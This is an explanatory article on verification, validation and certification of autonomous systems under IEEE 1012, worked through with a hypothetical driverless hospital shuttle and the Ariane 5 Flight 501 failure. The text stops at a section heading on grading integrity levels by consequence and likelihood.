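# Verification, validation and certification of autonomous systems, and the role of IEEE 1012

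## What verification, validation and certification each establish

Engineers and authorities use verification, validation and certification to build confidence in a system before people depend on it. Verification means gathering objective evidence that a product meets its stated requirements. Validation means gathering evidence that the requirements and the finished system solve the right problem and satisfy the intended use. Certification is a formal finding, by an authorised or independent body, that a system conforms to a rule or standard. Makers of aircraft and medical devices have long used all three. Driverless cars, delivery drones and care robots need them too, but the old methods suit these machines poorly because their makers cannot list in advance every situation they will meet.

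IEEE 1012 is the general engineering standard for verification and validation (V&V). It comes from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association whose volunteer committees write technical standards. The 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) covers software, including its interactions with hardware, operators and surroundings. Later editions extend to whole systems, and the current edition, IEEE 1012-2024, was published in August 2025. Use of the standard is voluntary, and following it does not certify a system. IEEE lists evidence "to support a formal certification process" among the benefits of V&V, but warns in the same document that meeting the standard's criteria does not automatically prevent loss of life or mission failure.

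### The basic terms and a driverless shuttle

A requirement is a stated condition that a system or one of its parts must meet. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), the vocabulary that certification bodies use, defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". If nobody has stated a need, verification cannot reveal that a product fails to meet it.

Suppose a driverless shuttle that carries patients and visitors around a hospital campus is required to stop at least ten feet (about three metres) from any pedestrian. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule to show how much a short requirement demands. The sensors have to perceive the pedestrian, the software has to decide what to do, and the brakes have to carry out the decision. Each part needs requirements in its own terms, and someone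 has to show that meeting them all satisfies the ten-foot rule. The rule is also vague. It doesn't specify whether the distance is measured from the bumper or from the sensor on the roof, or whether a person in a wheelchair counts as a pedestrian.

The shuttle is an autonomous system because it chooses its own actions toward a goal, with little human intervention, in surroundings that nobody can fully predict. A robot on an assembly line may also work alone, but Leahy and colleagues call it automated because the factory controls its surroundings so tightly that engineers can predict everything it will do. The boundary of autonomy is not sharp. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that plans its own path while a remote controller sets the overall goal. Similarly, the hospital fixes the shuttle's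 route, and the shuttle decides when to slow down, steer around a parked van or stop.

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by programmers. In the shuttle, this is the pedestrian detector, which engineers trained on labelled camera images instead of writing code to describe what a pedestrian looks like. Autonomy and learning are separate properties. A system can choose its own actions using hand-written rules, and photo album software can use a learned detector without making any important decisions. Some learned components keep changing after release, so the evidence engineers gathered beforehand may no longer describe the system in use.

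The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system's designers intend it to work. The term comes from the car industry, where it covers weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. For the shuttle, it might be the campus loop in daylight, without snow, at no more than twelve miles per hour. Evidence about the shuttle applies to those conditions, so a summer of faultless stops on dry asphalt is weak evidence of how well it would stop in January.

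### Who acts, on what evidence, and with what result

Engineers, either the developer's own or a separate team, do most of the verification, looking for evidence on each requirement in turn. For the ten-foot rule, they might push a dummy into the shuttle's path on a test track at a range of speeds and measure the gap, run many thousands of simulated encounters, and inspect the braking code. They might also prove mathematically, on a simplified model of the controller, that a detected pedestrian always triggers braking early enough. The track test uses the real shuttle but covers only a few dozen cases, while the proof covers every case in the model but assumes that the sensors have already detected the pedestrian.

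The result is a record of what the evidence supports for each requirement. IEEE acknowledges that this falls short of certainty. Because system conditions can combine in unlimited ways and the available techniques are finite, a project can aim only for "a reasonable body of evidence" that the software is correct. In the 2004 edition, verification also covers whether each stage of development followed the applicable standards and met the criteria for starting the next one, so the engineers compare the design with the requirements, and the code with the design, before any shuttle exists.

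Validation needs people who know the use. Engineers can organise it, but they cannot judge from the specification alone whether it is right. For the shuttle, those people are patients, porters, ambulance drivers and anyone who crosses the road. The evidence comes from watching the system at work and questioning the assumptions behind it. IEEE's examples include checking whether the software models physical laws correctly and uses the proper assumptions about the system. According to the entry *validation* (2024) in Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), validation gives confidence that a system can accomplish its intended use in its operational environment. The conditions of use may be real or simulated. Validation ends in a judgement that the system is fit for that use, or in a list of requirements to be rewritten.

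Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's determination of whether a system complies with regulations, and they describe the assessment as "legal, rather than scientific". The assessors may run tests, but much of the evidence they examine comes from the developer, and they judge it against a rule that somebody else wrote. The body then issues or withholds the certificate.

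### How the three findings come apart

Suppose the shuttle passes every braking test. At the hospital's main entrance, people waiting to board stand at the kerb, well within ten feet of where the shuttle has to pull in. The shuttle stops short of them, as required, and stays there. The engineers have verified that it meets its requirement, but it is not valid because it picks nobody up. More dangerously, if the specification defines a pedestrian as a person on foot, the detector can satisfy that definition on every test image while the shuttle drives on toward a patient in a wheelchair.

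Suppose a shuttle has run for a year without hurting anyone. Staff like it and patients arrive on time, but the company never measured a stopping distance or kept a test record. As far as anyone can tell, the shuttle is valid in use, but nobody has properly verified it. Perhaps it stops at six feet on wet leaves and has avoided injuries partly because pedestrians step back. When the company changes its brake supplier, it will have no earlier figures to compare with the new braking. A strict reader of IEEE 1012-2004 would not call this shuttle validated, because IEEE's fuller definition of validation includes satisfying the system requirements assigned to the software. The shuttle counts as valid but unverified only if validation means fitness for use alone.

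A shuttle can also be verified and valid but have no certificate. The authority may not have finished its review, or there may be no rule to certify against. Fisher and colleagues compared several fields and found some where they expected considerable autonomy but saw little regulation. In those fields, the lack of a certificate is not evidence that a machine would fail verification or validation.

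A shuttle can also be correctly certified when it is neither verified nor valid, because a certificate covers only the rule behind it. If the rule concerns lights, doors and brake force, and the shuttle complies, the certificate is correct even if nobody has tested the ten-foot requirement or watched a passenger try to board. This could happen with autonomous systems because most existing standards, as Fisher and colleagues observe, contain little or nothing about autonomy and uncertainty. By contrast, an assessor who makes a mistake or trusts false records issues a certificate that is wrong under its own rule.

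### Competing definitions

Most engineers remember the distinction between verification and validation in the form given by Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the American company TRW. In 1984, Boehm summarized verification as the question "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", according to GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, a textbook extract. The source is *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (Boehm, 1984), which followed a 1979 conference paper with nearly the same title. Its subject was specifications, as the title indicates, and its aim was to find problems early in a project, when they are relatively easy to handle. *Verification and Validation in Artificial Intelligence* (Kanal, 2019), a set of slides from the Software Engineering Institute, rephrases the pair as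 solving the problem correctly and solving the correct problem.

The two questions are easy to remember but little help in settling disputes, because neither specifies what to compare the product with. The formal definitions do specify this, but they differ on what the product should be compared with.

ISO 9000, the vocabulary of quality management, gives the clearest contrast between verification and validation. Electropedia's *verification* (2015), which follows the 2005 edition of ISO 9000, defines verification as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". The 2015 edition defines validation in the same form, but replaces the specified requirements with "the requirements for a specific intended use or application". The activity is therefore the same, but the requirements come from the intended use instead of the specification.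 That use may well impose requirements that the specification omits, such as being able to reach passengers at the kerb. ISO has since replaced the 2015 edition with *Quality management* (2026), which modifies some of the definitions.

IEEE 1012-2004 gives two definitions of validation. The longer one is close to Boehm's question and defines validation as providing evidence that the software satisfies the system requirements assigned to it, solves the right problem, and satisfies intended use and user needs. The shorter one, from IEEE's 1990 software glossary, defines validation as evaluating a system, during or at the end of development, to determine whether it "satisfies specified requirements", which is almost word for word the test ISO 9000 uses for verification.

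The glossary defines verification as checking whether the products of one development phase satisfy the conditions imposed at the start of that phase. On this older view, verification and validation differ in how much of the development they cover. Comparing the shuttle's braking code with the braking design would be verification, and comparing the complete shuttle with the ten-foot rule would be validation. Neither step would check whether ten feet was a sensible rule. Some older usage did include that check. Kanal quotes a definition of "verification and validation" as a single process that begins with whether the requirements are "complete and correct", but the glossary's separate definition of validation leaves this out.

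The ambiguity could matter in a contract. Suppose the hospital's contract requires the supplier to "validate" the shuttle, as IEEE 1012-2004 defines the word. The supplier could choose the glossary definition, measure gaps on a test track and declare the work done. A supplier who must conform to the whole standard has less room to do this, because conformance requires a set of minimum tasks and the standard's opening description of the validation process repeats the longer definition.

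ISO/IEC 17000 uses these terms in yet another way. Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces several of its entries, and Gaia-X's *Verification* defines the term as "confirmation of truthfulness", based on objective evidence that the thing under assessment meets its specified requirements. That thing may be a claim as well as a product. A verification body could therefore check a company's statement that its shuttles completed ten thousand trips without a collision, whereas an engineer who calls a shuttle "verified" may mean that it stops where it should. ISO/IEC also counts verification, along with testing, inspection, validation and certification, among the activities of conformity assessment, which is the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled.

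Definitions of verification can also overlap with certification. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, part of an online reference work for systems engineers, lists a Project Management Institute definition in which verification includes checking compliance with a regulation and is "often an internal process".

### Validating requirements, validating products

Engineers can ask Boehm's question about the right product at two stages. Before they build anything, they can validate the requirements by taking the ten-foot rule to the hospital's porters and asking what would happen at the main entrance. A porter could point out the problem in a minute, and correcting it would mean changing a few sentences. Engineers can also validate the finished shuttle by running it with passengers in the conditions of use. Neither check replaces the other. People reading a specification cannot foresee everything,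 for instance that visitors will learn to halt the shuttle by stepping toward it. A trial can expose that, but only after the company has paid for the design. A claim of validation is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what was validated.

### Accreditation, licensing and acceptance

ISO/IEC 17000 uses the concept of attestation to explain certification and several similar decisions. Gaia-X's *Attestation* defines it as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated fulfilment of the specified requirements. When the maker issues the statement about its own product, it is called a declaration. Gaia-X's *Certification* uses "certification" only for attestation by a third party, a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. The statement conveys assurance but is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

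Accreditation applies to the assessing body, such as a laboratory that tests the shuttle, rather than to the shuttle itself. Gaia-X's *Accreditation* describes it as a formal demonstration of that body's competence, impartiality and consistent operation. A licence is permission to carry on an activity, such as running a passenger service on public roads, and an authority can refuse one to an operator whose vehicles are all certified. Acceptance is the customer's decision. IEEE defines acceptance testing as formal testing that enables a customer, user or other authorised entity to determine whether to accept a system. The hospital could reject a certified shuttle because its doors are too narrow for a bed.

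Fisher and colleagues expect certification to involve external review, typically by a regulator. ISO/IEC, however, lists regulators who apply product legislation as an example of second parties, which represent users' interests, and its vocabulary has no special term for a second party's attestation. Because ISO/IEC reserves "certification" for third parties, a government's approval of a driverless shuttle would not strictly be certification. Most writers on autonomous systems ignore this restriction. In the broader sense, certification is a formal finding by an authorised or independent body, which includes both regulators and third parties.

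### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked well on an earlier rocket.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures a launcher's attitude and movement. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, one active and one in reserve, with identical hardware and software and a design almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One function aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after liftoff, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On early Ariane models, this let the crew restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need this feature. The project kept the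 function for commonality, and the Board presumed this was because changing software that worked seemed unwise.

While it ran, the function calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gains horizontal velocity considerably faster than Ariane 4 early in flight. After about 37 seconds, the value became too large to convert, and the software raised an error. The processor then shut down, as the specification required after any such error. The reserve unit had failed in the same way one data cycle (72 milliseconds) earlier. The active unit sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which interpreted it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. Aerodynamic loads tore the boosters from the main stage, and the launcher self-destructed.

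The project partners had examined conversions of this kind, found seven variables at risk, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one whose conversion failed, to keep the computer's workload under 80 per cent. They had reasoned that those three values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data in this analysis, and the partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification.

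This is the same problem as with the shuttle at the hospital entrance, but it cost much more. Testing the unit against its specification could not reveal the problem, because the specification did not include the new flight path. The equipment tests were rigorous, and on environmental factors they went beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need. The project had planned to include the two real units in the large simulations of the whole flight, but later decided to use software models instead. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted the technical arguments for that decision, but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that the unit's own qualification tests, or its previous use on Ariane 4, had validated it.

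The accident involved more than a failure of validation. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the agency's summary of the inquiry, quotes the Board's conclusion that "specification and design errors" caused the loss of guidance, and stopping a healthy processor in mid-flight was a poor design choice on any trajectory. The classification also depends on which level of the system is considered. The inertial unit's requirements were wrong because they did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory, which is a matter for validation. But flying that trajectory was a requirement for the launcher as a whole, so testing the complete flight control system against it would have been verification.

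The supplier could have run a ground test by mounting the unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated accelerometer signals for the predicted Ariane 5 flight. The Board concluded that this test would have exposed the fault, and that nobody ran it mainly because the specification did not include the trajectory.

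## What IEEE 1012 requires at each stage of development

The Ariane 5 failure began with a flawed specification. Under IEEE 1012, engineers start checking before the specification is finished. They check whatever the developers produce at each stage, from the first concept of the system to the copy installed at the customer's site.

### Editions from 1986 to 2024

The first edition of IEEE 1012, published in November 1986, was a standard for software verification and validation (V&V) plans (IEEE, 1986). It covered plans for all software but defined a minimum set of tasks only for critical software. The 1998 edition dropped "Plans" from the title and described the V&V processes themselves. According to IEEE (2025), that edition has engineers assess software together with its hardware, operators, users and surroundings. IEEE describes the changes in the 2004 edition as minor, but they made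 security analysis a required task.

In May 2012, IEEE extended the standard from software to whole systems. The 2012 edition has a clause on the processes common to all V&V, followed by separate clauses for system, software and hardware V&V (IEEE, 2012). This wider scope suits the shuttle better, since its stopping distance depends on brakes and tyres as well as code. IEEE approved the next edition in May 2016 and published it in September 2017, with "Hardware" added to the title (IEEE, 2017).

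IEEE authorised the revision that became the 2024 edition in May 2018, approved it in November 2024 and published it in August 2025. The new edition has 309 pages, compared with 223 in the 2012 edition. Its scope statement lists four groups of life cycle processes: agreement, organisational project-enabling, technical management and technical (IEEE, 2025). The 2016 edition had seven, including separate groups for implementing, supporting and reusing software (IEEE, 2017).

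The new edition deals with learned components in some form. IEEE (2025) lists "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "adaptive" among its keywords, but the published summary, scope and purpose mention none of these. It is therefore unclear whether the edition requires new tasks for a part such as the shuttle's pedestrian detector or only offers advice.

The basic structure of IEEE 1012 seems to have lasted. According to IEEE's purpose statement, the 2016 edition defines a set of tasks with required inputs and outputs, a minimum set for each of four integrity levels, and the contents of a V&V plan. The 2004 and 2024 editions have the same stated aims, and the 2024 keywords still include traceability, interface, hazard, security and risk analysis. The 2004 tasks are therefore a fair guide to how the standard works, although the details may have changed.

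### Processes, activities and tasks

The 2004 edition of IEEE 1012 divides the life of a project into six processes: management, acquisition, supply, development, operation and maintenance. Each process contains activities, and each activity contains tasks. Development has 59 tasks across six activities: concept, requirements, design, implementation, test, and installation and checkout. The software's integrity level determines which of these tasks a project must perform and how thoroughly. The shuttle's braking software would rank near the top of the scale, so its checkers would have to do nearly everything described below, including running their own tests.

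For each task, IEEE 1012 specifies what to check, the inputs needed and the outputs required. The usual outputs are a task report of the results and an anomaly report for each problem. Hazard, security and risk analyses recur in all six development activities because a design or code can introduce a danger that was absent from the concept.

Some of the work starts before the hospital has chosen a developer. When the hospital drafts its call for tenders, the checkers compare the system requirements in it with what users need. They also assess whether the proposed technology can meet those requirements and whether a test could show that it does. Before the hospital signs the contract, they similarly compare it with user needs.

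### Concept

During the concept activity, the developers choose an overall solution and divide the system requirements among hardware, software and operators. The checkers receive a statement of user needs and the concept documents, which may include a feasibility study, a draft architecture and the governing regulations. Validation begins at this stage, before the shuttle is built, because IEEE wants the checkers to ensure "that no false assumptions have been incorporated in the solution".

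At this point, the concept might turn the ten-foot rule into a detection range. The shuttle travels at up to twelve miles per hour, or 17.6 feet per second. The concept allows half a second between a pedestrian coming into range and the brakes acting, during which the shuttle covers 8.8 feet. The brakes then slow it by 6.6 feet per second every second, because harder braking might throw standing passengers to the floor. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, which comes to 23.5 feet. Adding the ten-foot gap gives a total of just over 42 feet, so the concept specifies a detector that recognises pedestrians 45 feet away.

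Requirements allocation analysis, one of the concept tasks, examines this division of labour. The arithmetic is correct but assumes a dry road. If wet leaves halve the deceleration, the shuttle needs about 47 feet to brake, and the detector has to recognise a pedestrian from about 66 feet. A checker who knows that the campus road runs under trees would report the dry-road figure as an anomaly. At this stage, the developers can still fix the problem cheaply by choosing a longer-range sensor or limiting the shuttle to nine miles per hour in the wet. Suppose they choose the longer-range sensor.

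The hazard analysis must give the severity and probability of each hazard and a way to reduce it. The shuttle's hazards would include colliding with a pedestrian and passengers falling when it brakes, and a measure that reduces one of these can make the other worse. For the security analysis, the checkers start from the owner's definition of acceptable risk and consider threats to confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability. A prankster who can make the detector report pedestrians who aren't there threatens availability, because the shuttle will stop and not move again. The risk analysis also covers project management. If the only supplier of the 66-foot sensor delivers late, the checkers should report it.

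Mistakes in the concept activity are unusually hard to recover from. IEEE 1012 lists user needs as a required input to two of the activity's seven tasks, and to none of the tasks in the five later development activities. In those later activities, the checkers mostly compare the developers' documents with one another, although the standard allows them to go back to earlier inputs and some later criteria mention user needs. If nobody tells the checkers at the concept stage that passengers wait at the kerb, the later tasks give them few reasons to find out.

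### Requirements

The developers next write a software requirements specification and a specification of the interfaces between the software and everything it exchanges data with. The checkers receive both, plus the concept documents.

The checkers begin with traceability, the recorded links between each requirement and the design, code and tests for it. They confirm that every system requirement involving software has led to at least one software requirement, and that every software requirement comes from a system requirement. Suppose the ten-foot rule leads to requirements for the detector's range and the strength of braking, but nobody has written one for the half-second delay. Programmers could then meet the specification with software that takes two seconds to react, during which the shuttle would travel 35 feet. The checkers would report that the software requirements do not fully cover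 the ten-foot rule.

The requirements evaluation applies six criteria: correctness, consistency, completeness, accuracy, readability and testability. A readable document must be unambiguous to its intended audience, so a checker should ask what counts as a pedestrian and which part of the shuttle the ten feet are measured from. A testable requirement must have an objective acceptance criterion, which "The software shall detect pedestrians reliably" lacks. A testable version would be "The software shall detect at least 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians in the agreed test set at 66 feet", though much of the difficulty then lies in choosing the test set.

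To help check that the specifications are complete, IEEE 1012 lists what they must cover, including exception handling, timing, capacity, start-up and self-testing. A checker working through the list would ask what the shuttle does when its camera fails. The list covers things that any software might need, but not details specific to this hospital, such as visitors' use of wheelchairs and mobility scooters.

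Interface analysis covers the data that passes between the parts. Each interface needs a stated format and performance criteria such as timing and accuracy. A typical finding would be that the detector's specification gives distances in metres while the braking software expects feet. In the hazard analysis, the checkers identify which software requirements contribute to each hazard and confirm that the software controls or mitigates that hazard.

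Test planning also starts now, long before there is anything to test. IEEE distinguishes four kinds of test. A component test exercises one part, such as the braking code, and an integration test exercises several parts together. A system test compares the complete system with its requirements, and an acceptance test helps the customer decide whether to take it. For each kind, the checkers write a plan, a test design that sets out the approach, cases with inputs and expected results, and step-by-step procedures. They spread this writing over several activities:

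| Kind of test | Plan | Test design | Cases | Procedures | Running the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Design | Design | Implementation | Implementation | Implementation |
| Integration | Design | Design | Implementation | Implementation | Test |
| System | Requirements | Design | Implementation | Implementation | Test |
| Acceptance | Requirements | Design | Implementation | Test | Test |

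The system test plan has to cover performance at boundaries and under stress, so starting it early means someone has to decide what the boundary of the ten-foot rule is while the rule is still easy to change. Early planning can also expose faulty requirements, because a requirement is probably at fault if an engineer cannot think of a test for it.

### Design

The design describes how the software will meet its requirements: what components it has, what each one does and what they exchange. The checkers trace the design in both directions, evaluate it by the same six criteria, and analyse its interfaces again in more detail. Suppose the distance sensor sits on the roof, four feet behind the front bumper, but the braking design treats its readings as distances from the bumper. Each component may match its own description, yet the shuttle would stop six feet from a pedestrian instead of ten.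 Interface analysis is the task most likely to catch this, because the checkers read both descriptions together.

IEEE also asks for evidence that the design introduces "no unintended features". For example, a designer might worry that the shuttle will get stuck at busy stops and add a routine that lets it creep forward at walking pace after thirty seconds at a standstill. Even if the routine is well designed and every requirement has a matching design element, the checkers will find no requirement for the routine when they trace it upward. They report it, and the developers then have to remove it or justify it with a new requirement. Since creeping forward could break the ten-foot rule, adding that requirement would force them to reconsider the rule.

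The same upward trace might have raised a question about the alignment function that kept running during Ariane 5's flight, but it would not have answered it. If a specification carried over from Ariane 4 had included the function, the checkers would have traced it to a requirement and could have moved on.

The hazard analysis at this stage checks whether the design implements the critical requirements correctly and adds no new hazards. The security analysis also covers risks from outside components that the software connects to, such as a mobile network that carries instructions from the hospital's control room.

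### Implementation and test

After the programmers write the code, the checkers receive it along with the design documents, the coding standards and the user documentation. They trace each piece of code to a design element and each design element to code. This is straightforward for the braking software. For the pedestrian detector, the trace leads from "recognise pedestrians" to a large table of numbers produced by training, and reading the table gives little idea of what the detector will recognise.

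The accuracy criterion covers truncation and rounding "in the system environment". If the code rounds distances to the nearest foot, the shuttle could stop 9.6 feet from somebody and record a ten-foot gap. On Ariane 5, an engineer applying this criterion would have had to ask how large the horizontal velocity value could become on the new flight path before converting it to a 16-bit integer. The unit's specification left out the trajectory data needed to answer that question, but asking it might have led somebody to look for the data.

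Component tests take place during implementation. The checkers run them, confirm that each result corresponds to a criterion in the test plan, and record every difference between actual and expected results. Integration, system and acceptance tests follow in the test activity. Suppose the detector and the braking controller both pass their component tests, but the controller reads new data only at fixed intervals, so the full reaction takes 0.7 seconds instead of 0.5. The extra 0.2 seconds adds 3.5 feet to the stopping distance. On wet leaves, a shuttle that first detects a pedestrian at 66 feet would stop less than seven feet away. The component tests could not have revealed the delay, because it arises between the two parts.

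The hazard analysis during testing includes the test equipment. For instance, a logging program on the shuttle's computer could slow the braking software and make the track test more dangerous than normal service.

IEEE uses "validate" in a narrow sense for these tests. Both system and acceptance testing check that the software satisfies the system requirements, which is verification as ISO 9000 defines it. Acceptance testing comes closer to checking the intended use, because its plan must address the operational environment and the adequacy of the user documentation. A good acceptance test at the hospital would include passengers at the main entrance, but the task does not require this if the acceptance requirements do not mention boarding.

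### Installation and checkout

A developer can test one version of a program and deliver another, so during installation the checkers confirm that the installed software matches the software that went through V&V, and that it starts, runs and stops as specified. They also audit the installation package for missing items and check the values that differ from site to site. On the shuttle, these might include the map of the campus loop, the speed limit and the distance between roof sensor and bumper. If the second shuttle has a longer nose and the installers copy the first shuttle's sensor-to-bumper distance, the second shuttle will stop too close to people even though its code is identical.

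IEEE's tasks continue through operation and maintenance, where the checkers assess proposed changes and decide which earlier work to repeat.

### The plan and the reports

The checkers must write the first version of a V&V plan before the requirements activity and maintain it throughout the life of the software. For every activity, the plan sets out the tasks, methods, inputs, outputs, schedule, resources, risks and assumptions, and the people responsible. It must also specify how the checkers will judge the results of each task, so they cannot quietly choose an easier standard after seeing them. A project may leave out a topic that does not apply, but it must record the omission and the reason in the plan.

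The plan also defines which anomalies count as critical, who has authority to resolve them and by when, and how much of a task the checkers must repeat when its inputs change. It names the people who can approve departures from the plan and describes how the project will protect V&V results from unauthorised alteration.

IEEE defines an anomaly as anything in the documentation or operation of software that "deviates from expectations based on previously ...". This is broad enough to include a misleading sentence in a manual, but it depends on an existing expectation. The shuttle's failure to reach waiting passengers is therefore an anomaly only if some reference document, such as the statement of user needs, requires the shuttle to be able to pick people up.

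The checkers must write a report on every anomaly they detect. In the report on the misplaced sensor reading, for example, they would identify the two conflicting design descriptions, explain that the shuttle would stop at six feet instead of ten, and classify the problem as critical. V&V managers then assess the problem's effect on the system. At major reviews, they combine the results so far and recommend whether the project should move to the next stage.

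Each activity ends with a summary report. The final report comes after installation or at the end of the V&V work. It summarises the tasks and their results, gives the status of every anomaly, assesses the software's overall quality and makes recommendations, which can include advice on acceptance and certification. It may list anomalies that remain open, because conformance to IEEE 1012 requires the checkers to record and evaluate problems but does not require the developers to have fixed them all.

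### Claims of conformance

IEEE uses "shall" for what a project must do to conform to the standard, and "should" and "may" for what is optional. Which items are optional is sometimes surprising. For example, the checkers *shall* document each anomaly, but their reports *should* go back to the developers as feedback. Under the introductory clause, V&V *should* also run in parallel with development. A project that ignored this advice would still have to meet the mandatory schedule for the first plan, so it could not leave everything to the end.

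A project can also conform for only part of the life cycle. The shuttle company could apply the standard to development but not to operation or maintenance, if it performs the minimum tasks for development and identifies the processes covered in its claim. It may adapt the tasks if its methods merge or remove development steps, as when a tool generates code directly from the design. If it applies the standard to existing software whose documents are missing, it can use other sources or reconstruct the documents.

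For these reasons, the statement that the shuttle "conforms to IEEE 1012" is of limited use to the hospital by itself. The hospital needs to know which edition the company used, which life cycle processes the claim covers and what integrity level each part received. It should also ask for the plan, which must list any waivers from the standard.

### Working assumptions

The tasks rest on several assumptions about the product and how people build it. The first is that somebody can write the requirements down. Most of the later tasks compare one document with another, so they cannot check important behaviour that appears in neither. A programmer can write "apply the brakes within half a second", but it is much harder to write down everything that makes a shape in a camera image a pedestrian.

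IEEE 1012 also treats completeness as verifiable. In practice, checkers can compare the software requirements with the system requirements and the list of standard elements. Both comparisons can succeed even if the system requirements omit a situation that the shuttle will encounter, so "complete" in a task report means complete relative to those documents.

Traceability assumes that the software has parts, and that each part does an identifiable job for an identifiable reason. The search for unintended features depends on this assumption. The creep routine was easy to find because it was a separate element of the design. If the shuttle had learned the same behavior through training, there would have been no separate element to trace.

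Each requirement also needs an objective criterion for testing, analysis or inspection. This favours requirements about measurable quantities such as distance and time. A rule that the shuttle be considerate toward frail pedestrians may matter just as much to the hospital, but the developers would have to replace it with something measurable, such as a lower speed near the entrance. Somebody would then have to judge whether that captured what the hospital meant.

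Finally, IEEE assumes that a finite number of checks can provide "a reasonable body of evidence", although it also says that V&V must examine whether the code is correct "for each possible variation in system conditions". Engineers can model the real world only to a limited extent, so they must also examine whether the limits of their models are realistic. A test of the ten-foot rule might vary just five conditions: the pedestrian's speed, direction and clothing, the light and the road surface. With ten values for each, there are 100,000 combinations. At three minutes per run, testing each combination once on a track would take 5,000 hours, and the results would not show the effect of a sixth condition.

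Simulation can cover far more combinations, but the project has to trust the simulator. Either way, IEEE leaves the project to choose which conditions to try and when to stop. The project "should" define its own criteria for a reasonable body of evidence by weighing the time available against the range of conditions. Experienced engineers can often defend such a choice for braking code with a few well-understood inputs, because they know where the code's behaviour changes and can test on both sides of each boundary. They know much less about where the pedestrian detector's behaviour changes, because nobody wrote those boundaries down.

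## How IEEE 1012 sets the rigour and independence of checks

Under IEEE 1012, the project gives each part of the shuttle an integrity level, because no project has the resources to check the passenger information screen as thoroughly as the pedestrian detector. In the standard's examples, the levels run from 1 to 4, with 4 requiring the most checking. The level reflects how much depends on the part, not how good the part is, so a level 4 component may still have many faults.

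IEEE does not require a particular scheme for assigning levels. The 2004 edition gives two examples, and a project that uses another scheme must map it to IEEE's four levels and record the mapping in its V&V plan. The current international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), also defines the concept without prescribing a set of levels. IEEE says the customer, supplier, developer and any independent authority should agree on the levels. An authority can also set them itself, as the US nuclear regulator does in its guidance for reactor safety software.

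### What a higher level changes

In the 2004 edition, hazard analysis is compulsory only at levels 3 and 4. Requirements allocation analysis, which exposed the dry-road assumption behind the shuttle's detection range, is compulsory only at level 4.

The level also affects who plans the tests and how deep the analysis goes. At levels 3 and 4, the checkers plan their own system tests, while at levels 1 and 2 they review the developer's plan. In IEEE's example of a hazard analysis, checkers at level 4 might consider the failure of each module and document the results formally. At level 3, they might consider only significant failures and record them informally during a design review.

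If a project wrongly puts the detector at level 2, it therefore doesn't have to perform the hazard analysis that might have revealed the mistake. The main safeguard against setting a level too low is criticality analysis, in which the checkers assign the levels and then review them as development continues.

A part that can influence another part with a higher level takes that higher level. The information screen would be level 1 on its own, but if it shares a computer with the braking software and could slow that software down, it needs the same level as the brakes. The developers therefore have a good reason to put the screen on a separate computer. The system takes the highest level of any of its parts.

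Under IEEE 1012, tools that insert or translate code, such as compilers and code generators, take the same integrity level as the software they affect. The program that trains the pedestrian detector is neither a compiler nor a code generator, but the same reasoning seems to apply, because a fault in training could change what the detector recognises without changing any code a programmer wrote.

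### Grading by consequence and mitigation

IEEE's main example scheme combines the harm that a malfunction would cause with the possibility of preventing or reducing that harm.

| Level | Result if the part does not work correctly | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Grave consequences, such as loss of life or loss of the system | None possible |
| 3 | The system cannot fulfil its intended use, with serious consequences such as permanent injury | Partial to complete |
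| 2 | The system loses an intended function, with minor consequences | Complete |
| 1 | The system loses an intended function, with negligible consequences | Not required |

IEEE does not grade driverless vehicles, so the shuttle's grades are only an illustration. Without a driver, the pedestrian detector is level 4, because if it misses someone, the shuttle may kill that person and nobody on board can intervene.

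The grade is less clear with an attentive driver. Suppose the shuttle normally starts braking 57 feet from a pedestrian, and it travels another 26 feet in the second and a half the driver needs to notice that it hasn't braked and press the pedal. On a dry road, it stops about seven feet from the pedestrian, which breaks the ten-foot rule but hurts nobody. On wet leaves, it hits the pedestrian at about seven miles per hour. The driver is therefore only a partial mitigation.

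The scheme doesn't clearly cover a failure that could kill someone but can be partly mitigated. Level 4 covers loss of life but specifies that no mitigation is possible. Level 3 allows for partial mitigation but lists no injury worse than a permanent one. A project could justify level 3 because the driver might intervene, or level 4 because someone could die. Level 4 is the safer choice, especially as a driver who has watched the shuttle brake correctly for months may have stopped paying attention.

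If the company chooses level 3, removing the driver raises the detector to level 4 even though its code has not changed. IEEE notes that procedures and design features can raise or lower a level, and it requires projects to keep their levels under review. Before running the shuttle without a driver, the company would have to carry out the tasks that are compulsory only at level 4 and repeat others in more depth, even after a year of trials with drivers on board.

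The company could try to replace the driver with another mitigation, such as a separate laser scanner on the bumper that triggers an emergency stop. The checkers may recommend such measures to reduce a level. The scanner would justify a lower level for the detector only if it still works when the detector fails. If heavy rain blinds both, the shuttle has no mitigation in that weather.

### Grading by consequence and likelihood

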